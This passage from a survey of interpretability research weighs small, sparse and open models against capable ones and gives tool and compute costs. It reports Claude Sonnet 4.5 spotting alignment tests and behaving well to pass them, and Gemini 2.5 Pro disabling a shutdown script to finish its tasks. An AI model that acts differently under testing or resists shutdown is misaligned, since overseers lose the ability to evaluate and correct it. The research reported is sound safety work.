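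Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability. They also had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to train a sparse model as capable as GPT-3 but don't expect to train a leading model this way.

They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one with four layers. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. The training rewarded the sparse model for matching the dense model's predictions, even when a run switched between models partway through. The researchers then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation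 mark. A similar edit, to make a line ending in "return True" look like one that begins with "while", had a weaker effect.

Two edits in one small model are a start, but they don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit. Making a model sparser can change how it does a task. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), researchers trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse, then compared the most important heads before and after. On the name task and the greater-than task, only about 40–50% were the same. The researchers had expected this because they wanted a simpler model, not a faithful copy, but it means a clear explanation of the sparse version can be wrong about the original.

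## Behaviour that small models lack, and the larger open models used to study it

Researchers can't find the mechanism behind a behaviour in a model that doesn't show that behaviour. DeepMind had to use the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla to study how models answer multiple-choice questions, because the 7-billion-parameter version couldn't pick the right letter. GPT-2 small, the Pythia models and models trained on children's stories also lack much of the behaviour that people now want explained.

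One behaviour that small models lack is recognising when they are being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind in December 2025, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction during the tests, misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8%. They could not have developed or checked this fix on GPT-2 small, because it does not recognise tests.

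### When the missing behaviours appear

Some of these behaviours depend more on training than on size.

| Behaviour | A model that shows it | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Describing itself as an AI assistant | OLMo 2, at roughly 1 billion parameters | Fine-tuning on example dialogues |
| Long written reasoning | A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model | Training on reasoning written by a much larger model |
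| Answering exam questions by letter | Chinchilla at 70 billion parameters, but not at 7 billion | Ordinary pretraining |
| Noticing tests and acting differently | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unknown; Anthropic keeps its size and training data secret |

These examples do not establish minimum model sizes. Newer models with a few billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions well above chance, so the Chinchilla result shows only the size required with one training recipe in 2022.

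A base model, which has only learned to predict text, may respond to a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced how models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters come to describe themselves. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the fine-tuning dialogues. Fine-tuning made first-person AI language the default, and a later stage, which trained the model to prefer some answers over others, suppressed most claims to the contrary. Fine-tuning used only around 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for pretraining.

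Small models lose their assistant behaviour easily, however. When Šekrst left out the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the tuned models largely went back to behaving like base models. When told to write its own diary, the tuned model described an ordinary human day, though it wrote as an AI in 12 of 25 entries when the prompt asked for a fictional diary. These experiments can't show whether a commercial assistant with far more post-training would behave differently.

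Long reasoning also reached small models soon after it appeared in large ones. In early 2025 Nanda's *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* recommended the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in the table as quite tractable to study. That model was trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, so researchers can use it to study how a model carries out long reasoning, but not how R1 learned to do it.

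In one project that Nanda's team supervised, researchers compared a base model with a version trained to reason. The two models' predictions differed mostly at the beginnings of certain sentences, such as those that start with "Wait" and recheck an earlier step. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could often continue sensibly. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only determined when to push it to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Training had apparently taught the model when to use an ability it already had, which researchers could not have learned from a model without that ability.

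Reasoning also makes the standard experiments harder. In the name task, a patch changes one prediction, and researchers can measure the effect with a single forward pass. A patch early in a 2,000-token solution can change every token the model writes afterwards. Because the model samples tokens at random, researchers need many new solutions to estimate the patch's effect. Generating 100 of them takes about 200,000 forward passes, one per token, to test a single patch. Gradient shortcuts also don't work across the sampling step.

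Researchers can also train a missing behaviour into an open model, for example by fine-tuning it on invented documents that describe it as behaving that way. Google DeepMind mentions work that used this method to study test awareness. Because researchers know what behaviour they trained in, they can check whether their methods find the right answer. But the behaviour may work differently from one that developed on its own, and the Google DeepMind team doesn't treat such models as a reliable stand-in for future systems. When no current model offers a good test, the team usually prefers to wait for one that does.

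### The case for more capable models

In 2022 Nanda told newcomers that a small model in a free notebook was enough for many important problems. In September 2025 he still recommended GPT-2 small for practising techniques, but he suggested Alibaba's Qwen3 models as the default for research and warned that a free notebook would soon become limiting. A few weeks earlier, in a call for trainee researchers titled *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he had written that he was now fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering models, and more excited about studying their high-level properties and putting interpretability to practical use.

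His team's main argument for the change is that small models are too different from the systems that matter. It doesn't count toy models or GPT-2 small among the settings it considers useful from many points of view, because research on them can too easily end up explaining quirks that won't generalise. The team doesn't rule out projects on small models, but it wants a more convincing reason for them. Other researchers have found differences between seeds and between model families, which suggests that this worry is reasonable.

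The other argument is that practical tasks give researchers better feedback. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. It now regards this as a mistake, because nobody knew what a better reconstruction score would make possible. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and a practical test showed that this was largely false. Autoencoders didn't beat the simple steering vector on Sonnet 4.5 either. The team still finds them useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

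A capable model also allows methods that don't involve its internals at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutting down came first, it always complied. An expensive search for a self-preservation circuit would have been a poor use of time. (This only works as long as the written reasoning is informative, which is one reason to keep developing other methods.)

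### The case for models small enough to check

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer for a long time. A full debugger shows all at once which assumptions were wrong. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model might only be pretending to cooperate.

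Gao also expects future AI to look very different from current models. Someone who finds a fix without knowing why it works cannot tell when it will stop working. On this view, the Sonnet 4.5 steering vector is useful but offers little assurance about the next model.

He argues that ambitious work does get feedback, because researchers can replace activations with values predicted from their explanations and measure how much worse the model gets. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. His group explained behaviours roughly as complex as the name task with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, far fewer parts than the circuit in GPT-2 small has. The comparison favours the newer work because his group trained its models to be simple, and he concedes that neurons picked at random from them are much harder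 to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. He proposes next building a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, from which researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

A commenter objected that full understanding is probably impossible because a capable model contains more detail about the world than any person could grasp. The commenter added that if the goal is only to answer particular questions more reliably, it is hard to see how that differs from the pragmatic goal. Gao would have to answer with results, and the results on the smallest models are discouraging.

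ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters from the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI safety group. In the family that the group has studied longest, a network reads numbers one at a time and must give the position of the second-largest. Its internal state is a list of numbers $h$, which it updates after each input $x_t$:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t)$$

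ARC asks whether researchers can estimate a model's accuracy by reasoning from its weights at least as precisely as by running it on random examples with the same amount of computation. For a 10-parameter model that reads two numbers, ARC derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of examples. ARC also more or less understands a 32-parameter model, but not a 432-parameter model that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time.

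Part of the 432-parameter model is easy to explain. Two of its 16 neurons, here called $a$ and $b$, follow approximately

$$a' = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad b' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-b)$$

where the primes mark the new values. Starting from zero, the inputs 3, 5 and 4 take $(a,b)$ to $(0,3)$, then $(3,2)$, then $(5,0)$. The sum is always the largest number so far, and $b$ shows by how much the latest number beat the previous record. Another neuron shows how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far. Two more track the largest number with one of the inputs left out, which helps to find the runner-up. Most of the other 11 neurons have many more connections, and the errors in these approximate descriptions build up. The group used the idea to design a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate, but it still can't say why the trained one gets 95.3%.

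Such a neat account of five neurons would probably count as a success in GPT-2 small, but here the researchers could see how much it left out. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August talk on the same models, Hilton (2026) still presented matching the accuracy of sampling as surprisingly difficult.

The two sides have partly different goals. DeepMind's team wants results that help with safety within about ten years, with extra weight on the next two to five. Gao and ARC want explanations that researchers can show to be complete. Small models are better for testing whether an explanation is complete, but researchers can't use them to study behaviour they lack. DeepMind's team is right that researchers need more capable models to study long reasoning or how a model recognises that it is being tested, and researchers will have to accept less complete explanations of those models.

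### What an outsider can run

Researchers can now study more capable models without working at the company that trained them, because much of the expensive preparation is available to download and some groups will run experiments for others.

In 2024, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for every layer of its open-weight Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Anyone can download an autoencoder, see which features a prompt activates, and strengthen or remove a feature to see how the answer changes. An autoencoder with 16,384 features for one layer of the 2B model takes up only about 0.3 GB, so the language model itself uses most of the memory.

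Circuit-tracing tools draw a graph of how features affect one another and lead to the model's prediction on a particular prompt. The features come from transcoders, often cross-layer ones, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. The open library circuit-tracer, released in May 2025, can make these graphs for Gemma 2 2B on a free Colab GPU. The website Neuronpedia draws them in a browser, so its users don't need a GPU.

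For models too large to download, the nnsight library lets users write an experiment on a laptop and send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American service that runs it on its own machines. Researchers can read and change activations in models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, but only in models the service hosts.

The table gives the memory needed for the weights alone, at two bytes per parameter.

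| Model | Weights | Hardware | What others have prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 GB | Free 16 GB notebook GPU | Autoencoders, circuit tracing |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18 GB | One 24 GB card, with little to spare | Autoencoders |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54 GB | One 80 GB card | Autoencoders, transcoders |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | Eleven 80 GB cards, or a laptop with remote access | Remote experiments |
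| Mistral Large 4 | 2,000 GB | Twenty-five 80 GB cards | – |

### What remains expensive

Mistral Large 4, whose weights became public in October 2026, has about a trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it needs four typical data-centre servers with eight cards each. At $2 per card per hour, this costs $64 an hour just to run the model. Storing each parameter in one byte halves the memory but changes the model slightly, so the results apply to the compressed version. Many models this large are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This reduces the computation, but all the parameters still have to be in memory, and different tokens pass through different parts of the network.

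Anyone who wants features for a model that nobody has prepared must train them. Barez and colleagues give the number of parameters in a full set of cross-layer transcoders as

$$N = \frac{e\,d^2}{2}\,(L^2 + 3L)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width of the residual stream and $e$ the number of features per unit of width. The squared $L$ comes from connecting every layer to all the later ones. With $e = 32$, GPT-2 small would need 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as the model has. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and a width of 3,584, so it would need 388 billion, about 42 times its own size, and 777 GB to store them at two bytes each.

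Training a set of transcoders for Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,844 hours on an H100 GPU, according to the same survey. An H100 is roughly three times as fast as the older A100 for this kind of work, so the compute required is of the same order as for training Pythia-2.8B from scratch. Researchers can use the published transcoders without repeating the training, but the compute required helps to explain why Barez and colleagues could list only a few studies that use transcoders.

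When researchers replaced all the MLP layers in an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. To explain a particular prompt, the software adds corrections for the transcoders' errors and keeps the attention patterns from the original run. The graph then matches the model exactly on that prompt, but it doesn't explain why each head attends where it does, which is often what researchers studying a circuit want to know.

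### Open weights without open training

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, conclude that closed models can't support mechanistic research and that even evaluating them is unreliable. Companies change a model without changing its name. Between March and June 2023, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60%. A hidden system prompt or filter may also cause what looks like the model's behaviour. A downloaded model stays the same and runs without a hidden prompt or filter.

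Michaelov and colleagues say, however, that open weights are only sometimes enough for mechanistic research, because some questions also require the training data or code. Patching can show which heads Qwen3 uses to answer a question. To show that it learned to do so from a particular kind of text, researchers would need to know what its training data contained and when the behaviour appeared. Ideally, they would also repeat part of the training with that text changed, as in the Pythia experiment on pronouns.

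*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists 23 model families. Of these, 21 have downloadable weights, but only a few, including Pythia and OLMo, also come with the training data and intermediate checkpoints needed to study training. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models so that others can replicate their results. The same advice suits research on training, even when a more capable model would be more interesting to study.

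Šekrst's study used Pythia and OLMo 2 because their makers had published the material needed to trace a phrase from the training text to the model's answers. Šekrst examined 66 pretraining checkpoints and four bodies of text, and could identify which of OLMo 2's three separate post-training stages introduced each habit. Researchers can't do the same for a frontier model whose developer keeps those stages private. They can still fine-tune an open-weight model on new text to see how that text can change it, but this doesn't show what the original training did.

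The Allen Institute's OLMo 3, released in November 2025, includes a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out long reasoning. The release also includes the model's training data and checkpoints from each stage of training, so researchers can study how this behaviour develops. Each checkpoint takes up 64 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a hundred of them would need 6.4 TB.
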